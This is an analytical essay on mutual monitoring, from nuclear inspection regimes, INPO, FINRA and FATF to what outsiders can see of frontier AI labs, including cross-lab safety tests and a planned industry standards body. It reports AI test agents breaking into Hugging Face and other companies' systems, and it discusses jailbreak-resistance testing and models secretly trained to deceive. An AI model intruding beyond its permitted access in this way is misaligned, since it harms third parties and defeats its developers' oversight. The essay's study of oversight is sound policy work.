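Everyone who has to punish a breach must be able to see it. In the ports example, excluding an offender for three rounds deters shirking only if the others detect at least 59 percent of skipped audits. Detection by one port is not enough, because if C reports that A has skipped an audit and B cannot check, B does not know whether C is telling the truth or pursuing a grudge. A's friends can also use that doubt as an excuse to do nothing.

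The members must agree on what counts as a breach. Suppose A thinks C's audit was a sham and B thinks it was adequate. When B refuses to punish C, A sees a second offence and may cut off B as well. Because members must also punish those who fail to punish, an honest disagreement can spread through the whole circle. A body that classifies conduct can prevent this if all members accept its rulings, including those that go against them.

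The members must also expect to keep dealing with each other. No port will pay for an audit in a round it knows is the last, because nobody can exclude it afterwards. A member that is about to go bankrupt or leave the agreement is in the same position. So is one that expects to stop needing the others soon, as a frontier lab might.

Finally, no member, and no group likely to act together, must be stronger than all the rest combined. Hurwicz warned that an equilibrium may take into account only the moves that the rules allow, while a player may gain by an illegal one. The ports in the example can audit, cooperate or refuse to cooperate. If A could send troops to occupy the other two harbours, the calculations about lost certificates would no longer matter. In the Genoese example, a clan with 110 fighters was stronger than its rival but weaker than its rival and the podestà together. With 130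 it could have beaten the two together, even if everyone in Genoa had seen the attack coming and agreed that it was a crime.

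## When powerful organisations inspect each other

A Genoese clan could see roughly how many soldiers its rival kept. Large modern organisations are harder to watch, because much of what matters happens out of their rivals' sight. They are also harder to punish, because they can often do without their peers for a while. Some still inspect each other, including two countries that can enrich uranium, the owners of America's nuclear reactors, and governments that check each other's defences against money laundering. A government or an international body backs most of these arrangements, so it is hard to tell how much the mutual inspection achieves by itself.

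### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments in Argentina and Brazil were expanding their nuclear programmes, and neither had renounced nuclear weapons. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) traces how this changed. The two countries agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy in 1980, and both had returned to elected government by 1985. Their technical experts then met every month to work out a common way of accounting for nuclear material. In 1991 the countries signed a treaty creating the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which verifies that neither is diverting material to weapons.

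Under the treaty, Argentines inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Most inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, but on a mission they answer only to ABACC's secretariat. An engineer who makes reactor fuel in Argentina knows what a fuel plant in Brazil should look like. ABACC officials told Dunlap that this gives their teams an advantage over international inspectors, who may not know a facility's technology in detail.

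According to *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021), written by agency staff, inspectors may audit a plant's records, count and weigh its nuclear material, take samples, and check the seals and cameras that ABACC has installed. In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors, who carried out 119 inspections across 75 facilities. The two countries contribute equally to its budget, which Dunlap put at about $5 million a year in 2022.

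The treaty provides few penalties. If inspectors find a discrepancy that nobody can explain, the secretariat reports it to a commission with two members from each country. The commission tells the country concerned, which must correct the problem. After a serious breach, the other country may suspend all or part of the treaty, or end it. There is no court and no fine, and neither side can outvote the other on the commission. The main deterrent to cheating is the prospect that the neighbour would stop accepting inspections and might start a weapons programme of its own.

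The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, also inspects both countries. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, which ABACC also signed, requires the IAEA to make its own measurements instead of relying on ABACC's. If the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed in peaceful use, its board may report the matter to the UN Security Council. However, the two agencies are not fully independent. Marzo and colleagues count about forty sets of common procedures for sharing equipment. Sharing saves money, but a flaw in one camera system could mislead both agencies.

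Both agreements also make an exception for submarines. Under the 1991 treaty, inspections stop while nuclear material is powering a vessel, and ABACC records only the total quantity and composition of the material. The IAEA can negotiate when its ordinary checks pause and resume, but it has no right to approve the activity or learn secret details about it. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine, so this exception will matter more in future.

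ABACC carried out more than 3,200 inspections in its first thirty years, and there is no public evidence that either country diverted material to a bomb. This good record is weak evidence that the inspections prevented a bomb, because the countries had already settled their main quarrel, over dams on the Paraná river, in 1979 and promised in 1985 to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of the officials Dunlap interviewed, thought trust had begun among engineers and only later reached politicians. She doubted the model would work elsewhere. ABACC may therefore have preserved a restraint that both countries already wanted, but it shows that former rivals can open their most sensitive plants to each other for decades at modest cost.

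### The owners of American reactors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them all. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant.

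A company that believes an accident at another company's plant could close its own reactors has a financial reason to inspect that plant. Suppose a badly run plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost another company $2 billion by forcing its reactors to close. The other company's expected loss is $2 million a year. If its share of the annual inspection cost is $100,000, inspection pays as long as it reduces the risk by more than 5 percent. After a very costly accident, federal law can also require every reactor owner to contribute more than $150 million per reactor to compensate the victims.

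Each company would still prefer the others to do the inspecting, so INPO collects dues and organises the work. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff on loan from other companies examines and grades each plant. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to private but highly critical peer review and to the involvement of chief executives, who must attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations. At that meeting, an executive whose plant has a poor grade faces others who could lose their own reactors because of that plant.

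INPO does not publish the grades. Secrecy makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, could withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

The grades can cost a company money, because the industry's insurers consult them. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The NRC is a further backstop, since it can fine a company or shut its plant.

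The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the NRC's backing. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the plant's managers for years but could not get them to change. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the company's directors that senior management was to blame. The company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. INPO had understood the problem well before then, but nobody lost their job over its criticism until the shutdown made it expensive for the company to ignore.

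No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, and emergency shutdowns have fallen sharply. INPO can claim only part of the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's lobby group, NEI, also credits a strong independent regulator and the companies' own safety culture. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives most of the credit to plant staff.

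The two sets of inspectors can also miss the same fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed, although the leak had gone on for years.

Some critics think INPO is too strict. The blogger Jack Devanney complains that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, and that INPO has no reason to weigh the cost of its demands. But membership is voluntary, and new companies may not see the benefit of joining. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme to start up new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another said it was too early to commit.

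The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by saying that the industry has a strong safety culture of its own, and told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's. That may be true, but after Peach Bottom it is a risky reason for the NRC to inspect less. If the NRC and INPO rely on each other, both may do less, like Sagan's guards.

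INPO also had an advantage that few industries share, because most of its members were local monopolies when it began. They did not compete for customers, so a company lost little by letting a neighbour's engineers study its methods.

### Brokers who must belong

Stockbrokers compete with each other, and American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that its members fund. FINRA has its own examiners, so firms do not inspect their rivals directly. It can demand documents and testimony, fine a firm, or expel it from the business. Some people have proposed a similar body for AI companies.

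The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Firms can then appeal the SEC's decisions in the courts. A history of failures shows that formal supervision is not enough, even though this arrangement seems to settle the question of who oversees the overseers.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied prices on Nasdaq, a stock market run by FINRA's predecessor, the industry's self-regulator. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares they almost never used odd eighths, such as three-eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC and the Justice Department investigated, and in 1996 the SEC censured the self-regulator for failing to police its dealers.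 The self-regulator agreed to spend $100 million on improving enforcement. Its members had an interest in the practice continuing, and two outsiders exposed it using public prices.

Both FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and the SEC, which oversees FINRA, had warnings about Robert Allen Stanford's fraud. Stanford sold about $7 billion of false certificates of deposit before his business collapsed in 2009. A review that FINRA commissioned found that at least five sources had given FINRA credible information about the scheme between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's inspector general found that SEC staff in Texas had suspected a fraud since 1997. A second overseer is of little use if it is as reluctant as the first to take on a difficult case.

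### Governments that grade each other

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) applies peer review to governments. Seven rich countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about forty members, with regional partner bodies that cover most other countries. Officials from several countries visit another country, interview its police, regulators and banks, and write a report that grades its laws and how well they work. All members then discuss the report, and FATF publishes it.

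A country with serious failings may go on the "grey list", which commits it to a timetable of reforms under closer monitoring. A second list, for the worst cases, includes Iran and North Korea. FATF cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of its national income. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime, and attributed this largely to pressure from international banks.

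The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no state above it, but its member states enforce its standards by punishing banks that ignore them, which gives banks their own reason to comply. In 2012, the British bank HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion after it let drug cartels launder money.

The Financial Action Task Force has put its own members on its grey list, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, but it has less influence over the most powerful ones. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade for identifying who really owns American companies. The United States did not have enough other failings to qualify for the grey list, and even if it had, few banks could have avoided dealing with the country that issues the dollar. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted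 American companies from the requirement.

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how governments' promises worked in practice. Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, across 182 countries, and asked for companies whose owners nobody could trace. International standards require such firms to check a client's identity, but nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. The countries with the most influence over the standards had put more pressure on small havens than on their own firms.

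### A code without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry feared a public backlash, much as the nuclear industry had, and in 1988 its main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. But they reported on their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

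In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used a federal register of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. A polluter could therefore look respectable by joining without doing much to reduce its emissions.

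Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, however, compared similar plants and estimated in 2013 that Responsible Care had reduced accidents by about two-thirds. But their companion study of pollution found that members' plants emitted more than comparable plants outside the programme. One possible explanation is that managers may welcome advice on preventing explosions, which injure the company's own workers and destroy its equipment, whereas cutting routine emissions costs the company money and mainly benefits other people.

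If so, a voluntary code can help members make changes that are already profitable but has little effect on unprofitable ones. None of these studies is an experiment, and companies that joined may have differed from those that did not in ways the researchers could not measure. The trade association later required its members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors, which suggests it no longer thought promises were enough.

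### Climate policy without a world authority

There is no world government that can make countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions. In 2009 Elinor Ostrom argued that people should not wait for a single global solution, because cities, companies and regions could start at once, learn from each other and build trust.

Her argument depended on local benefits. Suppose a country can spend $10 billion on cleaner power and prevent $30 billion of climate damage worldwide, 2 percent of it at home. The country gains only $0.6 billion from this, so it would not act on that ground alone. If cleaner air also saves it $9.5 billion in medical costs, its total gain is $10.1 billion and the investment pays for itself. But spending another $10 billion on cuts might clean the air much less, and the country would again have a reason to leave the work to others.

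Jordan, Huitema and colleagues (2018), in *Governing Climate Change*, assessed how far events had supported Ostrom's argument. They found that cities, companies and charities were doing a great deal, much of it for reasons such as saving energy. Having many centres also provided some resilience. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, about 900 American businesses and 300 mayors declared that they would keep to it.

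Monitoring was the weakest part. Ostrom had expected people to organise it themselves, but most international networks of cities had few or no provisions for checking what members did. Some networks mainly restated existing goals. About 40 percent of the partnerships that governments and private bodies launched at a 2002 summit had quietly failed. States had started about a third of the cross-border initiatives, so the activity was less independent of governments than it looked.

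The Paris Agreement requires countries to report their emissions, and outside groups such as Climate Action Tracker compare the results with what countries promised. But each country sets its own target, and missing it is not in itself a breach of international law. A country can also leave, as the United States did for the second time in January 2026. The arrangement includes monitoring but no sanctions, and the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air is still rising.

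This record does not show that a world authority would do better. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries, but Jordan and colleagues note that most states were still only loosely bound. Climate policy is also an unusually hard case because the benefits of restraint are spread across the world and over centuries, whereas a nuclear operator who tolerates a dangerous neighbour could lose his own business within a year.

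### Whether the state supplies the force

These cases support a serious objection to the idea of self-governance. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2014) argued in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons* that successful self-governance often needs a higher level of government. The state can threaten to impose a solution if the parties do not agree on one. It can also supply neutral information, provide a place to negotiate, and help monitor and punish. California's courts and engineers did most of this for the groundwater pumpers.

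Mansbridge drew this list largely from Ostrom's work. Two of Ostrom's eight design principles, those on recognition and nesting, already give higher bodies a role. The objection therefore applies less to Ostrom than to people who cite her as proof that communities can manage without a state.

INPO fits the objection well. Its members feared harsher regulation, and the NRC's order to shut Peach Bottom succeeded after years of peer pressure had failed. FINRA would lose most of its power if firms could resign and keep trading. Responsible Care lacked comparable backing for its codes, and it did not reduce pollution. Political scientists call the effect of threatened government intervention the "shadow of hierarchy". Self-regulation may therefore weaken once an industry stops expecting the government to step in.

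ABACC fits less well. Nobody above Argentina and Brazil could easily have compelled them to accept inspectors, and the Security Council might have failed to agree on a response to a breach. But both were states with armies, borders and the ability to build weapons of their own, so they did not need to rely on anyone else's force. A private company that catches a rival cheating, by contrast, cannot lawfully seize its equipment or arrest its executives.

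Defenders of polycentric governance can accept that mutual monitoring usually needs state backing and still deny that it needs an apex authority. The body that backs an arrangement can have limited powers and answer to others, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Who can act if the members fail | Who can restrain that body |
|---|---|---|
| ABACC | The IAEA's board, by reporting to the UN Security Council | Member states, which choose the board; five countries with vetoes in the Council |
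| INPO | The NRC, by fining or shutting a plant | Courts and Congress |
| FINRA | The SEC, by overruling or disciplining it | Courts and Congress |
| FATF | Governments, by penalising banks | Each country's own courts and legislature |
| Responsible Care | Environmental regulators, but only where the law is broken | Courts and legislatures |
| Paris Agreement | No body with power to penalise a missed target | Not applicable |

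FINRA, a private regulator, tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the decision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the expulsion until the SEC could review it. FINRA needed the state's authority to expel the firm, and the court, another part of the state, limited how FINRA could use that authority.

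A backing authority with narrow powers also has less to gain from using them. The NRC, for instance, can close a reactor but does not take ownership of it.

This reply depends on the checks in the right-hand column working independently of each other. In the United States, the president nominates the members of both the NRC and the SEC. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without giving a specific reason. If a president can replace commissioners who resist, then INPO and FINRA both depend in part on one person, even though they appear to have separate backers. Courts and Congress can object, but the regulator may have changed course before they act.

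The government may also want what the inspected companies produce. Camacho reports that the White House aims to quadruple American nuclear power by 2050 and has directed the NRC to shift effort from oversight to licensing. An official with that goal has a reason to excuse a plant that other operators consider unsafe, and those operators cannot close it themselves.

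## What labs and outside evaluators can see of each other

American reactor owners send engineers to inspect one another's plants, which is easier because few of them compete for customers. Frontier labs do compete, and a rival's inspector would see the methods a lab most wants to keep secret. No lab has a standing right to inspect another. Outsiders can learn more about some parts of a lab's work than others.

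| Object | Who can look, apart from the lab's managers and staff | Whose permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Anyone with an account, including evaluators and rival labs | Nobody's, if they keep to the terms of use |
| Unreleased models | Evaluators and government testers whom the lab admits | The lab's |
| Training runs | Suppliers of chips and computing, who see the scale but not the content | The lab's, for anything beyond the scale |
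| Decisions inside a lab | The board, and any official or journalist whom an employee tells | The lab's, unless an employee speaks without it |

### Released models

A lab that sells access to a model also lets anyone test it. Outside testers may still have ties to the industry. In 2025, for example, several labs sponsored the security start-up Gray Swan's contest to find weaknesses in AI agents.

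METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, also tests released models. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This requires tasks of that length and skilled people to attempt them. As models improve, the tasks get longer and testing costs more, so a small charity may struggle to keep up.

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results that August. Each lab relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic put OpenAI's models in simulated situations designed to elicit misbehavior. It found that o3, which reasons step by step before answering, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful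 requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but were worse than o3 at resisting prompts meant to bypass their safeguards. On one set of factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

Some of these findings are easier to believe because they went against the interest of the lab that published them. Anthropic, for example, reported that a competitor's model behaved better than its own. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, and either lab could have refused to take part. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic alone decided whether to keep access open for safety testing, which it said it would do.

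*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) cites a survey of specialists that found little support for labs scrutinising each other, which was then only a proposal, although 98 percent of the 51 respondents thought that labs should test their models for dangerous abilities. Inspection by a rival is awkward because the rival may exaggerate faults or copy what it sees.

Tests of released models also reveal little about what a lab's leaders could do with the models they keep to themselves. Someone planning to misuse AI to gain power would have no reason to use the version that everybody can examine.

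### Unreleased models

Outsiders can test a model before its release only if the developer invites them. In early cases that Alaga and Schuett describe, OpenAI let METR (then called ARC Evals) examine GPT-4 before release, and Anthropic did the same with Claude.

The access has since deepened. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways it had considered. That conclusion rested partly on OpenAI's answers, which METR could not check for itself. METR has said it takes no payment from labs for such work, which removes one common reason to doubt an auditor. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

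The length of access matters because dangerous behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. An evaluator with time for 500 runs has about a 39 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. If a lab runs the model a million times a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times, but someone at the lab still has to notice it.

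The US government also tests some unreleased models, through agreements between the labs and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a second route. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026), under the order a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a framework for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release.

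The framework is voluntary, but labs have reason to cooperate. That summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own.

The government has not published the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which an advocacy group and its allies sent to Trump in September, objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what officials may do with a model once they have it, or who would stop them from using it for their own purposes. This is a practical case of the regress of oversight, because nobody outside the government can check how it oversees the labs.

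A California law, SB 53, requires AI developers to provide reports instead of access. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*, developers must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Because the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a lab doesn't have to report an incident it hasn't noticed.

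### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

A lab can be slow to notice what its own models are doing. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intrusion into its systems, contained it and reported it to law enforcement. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI did not connect the activity to its own tests until days after Hugging Face had dealt with it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

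OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's agents had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs.

Like the Valencian farmer who is next in line for water, Hugging Face was well placed to see a problem and stood to lose from it, so it had strong reason to watch. It also did not need OpenAI's permission to guard its own systems. The case is good evidence that potential victims can monitor better than the party responsible.

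However, victims can report only the harm that reaches them. If a lab's leaders secretly trained a model to obey them above everyone else, no other company would find an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who was behind the intrusion, and the public learned the source because OpenAI disclosed it.

### Training runs

A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. Outsiders can form a rough idea of its size. Researchers estimate the power of data centres from satellite images and building permits, and companies that sell chips or rent out computers know how much a lab has bought or rented. None of this reveals what the lab is teaching the model, since training a model to deceive uses as much electricity as training it to be honest.

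European Union law requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a computing-power threshold. In the United States, a 2023 order by President Biden made developers report their biggest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

This gap matters most to people who want the labs to slow down together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They said the world does not have these tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that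 the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify whether a slowdown was really happening.

Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although all would do better if nobody did. Suppose that two labs each value slowing down together at 10, racing each other at 5, racing while the other slows at 15, and slowing alone at 0. Whatever one lab does, the other does better by racing. Now suppose that each promises to slow as long as the other does. If a lab cheats, the other discovers it in time with probability *d* and starts racing too. The cheat expects

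5*d* + 15(1 − *d*),

which is less than the 10 it would get by keeping its promise only if *d* is above one half. With these numbers, a promise to slow down is worth making only if each lab has a better than even chance of spotting a secret training run by the other. Satellite images might achieve that for a vast new data centre. They would not reveal a lab that used an existing one for a forbidden purpose, such as training a model to design its successor.

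### Decisions inside a lab

A lab's employees see far more than any evaluator, so how much everyone else can learn depends on what employees are allowed to say. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

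Alaga and Schuett proposed that labs set up programmes for employees to report secretly skipped safety tests to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. SB 53 has since barred labs in California from punishing staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The protection does not cover most other employees or disclosures to the press.

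People still talk to the press. On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the newspaper had seen company emails. Emails are better evidence than an anonymous employee's memory because they date from the time of the decision. But the public read about the warnings ten weeks after the breach became known, whereas a regulator with a right to see safety complaints could have read the warnings before the breach happened.

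The board of directors is supposed to see what managers decide, but it too depends on what managers tell it. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

Outsiders can also read a lab's published rules without being able to tell whether the lab is following them. OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches a level of risk it calls "critical", the company will pause development until it can build better controls. Several outside specialists thought the Hugging Face breach might have reached that level. By late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did, though the company had shut down the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

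### The Joint Commitment

The companies' main joint response to that summer's failures was a one-page document. On 29 September 2026, the day of the New York Times report, Trump and six technology executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each must put in place:

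1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
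4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The third layer, if companies follow it, would give auditors more access than most have had, because they can't judge controls during training without seeing some of the training run. The fourth layer would make it harder for executives to keep bad news from the board.

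But each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to that company's board. None of the four layers gives other signatories, the government or the public a right to see the results. If a lab's leaders controlled its board, they could weaken the second, third and fourth layers at once.

The document also has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch and says it refers vaguely to laws or regulations that might follow. Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called it a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it did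 not answer other questions about governing frontier AI.

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept these commitments. The average score was 52 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent.

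Scores were lowest on the promise to secure model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 percent, so even they left a good deal undisclosed.

A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights well and said nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But other companies get no reassurance from a promise if they can't see whether it is kept. The irrigators Elinor Ostrom studied kept their promises partly because they could see their neighbours doing so, and a lab that suspects its rivals of breaking their promises has a reason to do the same.

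Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form others can verify. An external auditor could confirm that a company protects its weights without revealing how. The Joint Commitment could therefore improve on the 2023 pledges if companies let auditors publish their conclusions.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an industry body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would write common safety standards. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese news report, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026 that the United States lead a body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, instead of creating a new federal agency.

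The three labs at first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the order did not win enough support within the administration. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. On 24 September, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the labs would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

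According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, the Authority would support third-party testing before a model's release and set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and decide who is qualified to audit models and labs. Standards for auditors would fill a gap, because a lab can currently hire a lenient evaluator and describe the result as an independent assessment.

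In late September the working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but several members doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Overlap would be useful only if each ran its own tests.

Membership was also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they might later if their models became capable enough. The Authority itself would set the capability threshold. Some in the industry feared that the founders would use it to keep competitors out. Others might instead worry that a lab that stays outside can take risks while the members bear the burden of caution.

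People under consideration for posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump's White House on AI until June 2026, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under Biden. Possible scientific advisers were METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as anyone, but there are so few such experts that the same people may end up advising a lab, its industry regulator and the government, and all three would then be likely to share their advisers' blind spots.

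Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that reports of the plan did not specify what enforcement powers the Authority would have. FINRA, which a federal agency supervises, can expel a firm from an industry in which the law makes membership compulsory. Without compulsory membership or federal supervision, a lab that disliked the Authority's findings could leave. The wider Joint Commitment suggests why this is hard to fix, since Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the standards body but signed the Joint Commitment, which committed them to less.

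### Safety or cartel

Competing companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing between competitors. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which means deciding whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

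On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate on the pace of development and on testing and auditing. He wrote that government mediation would help and that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for an exemption or a new law. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it, Anthropic and Google were working on common standards, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks had begun before Amodei's essay.

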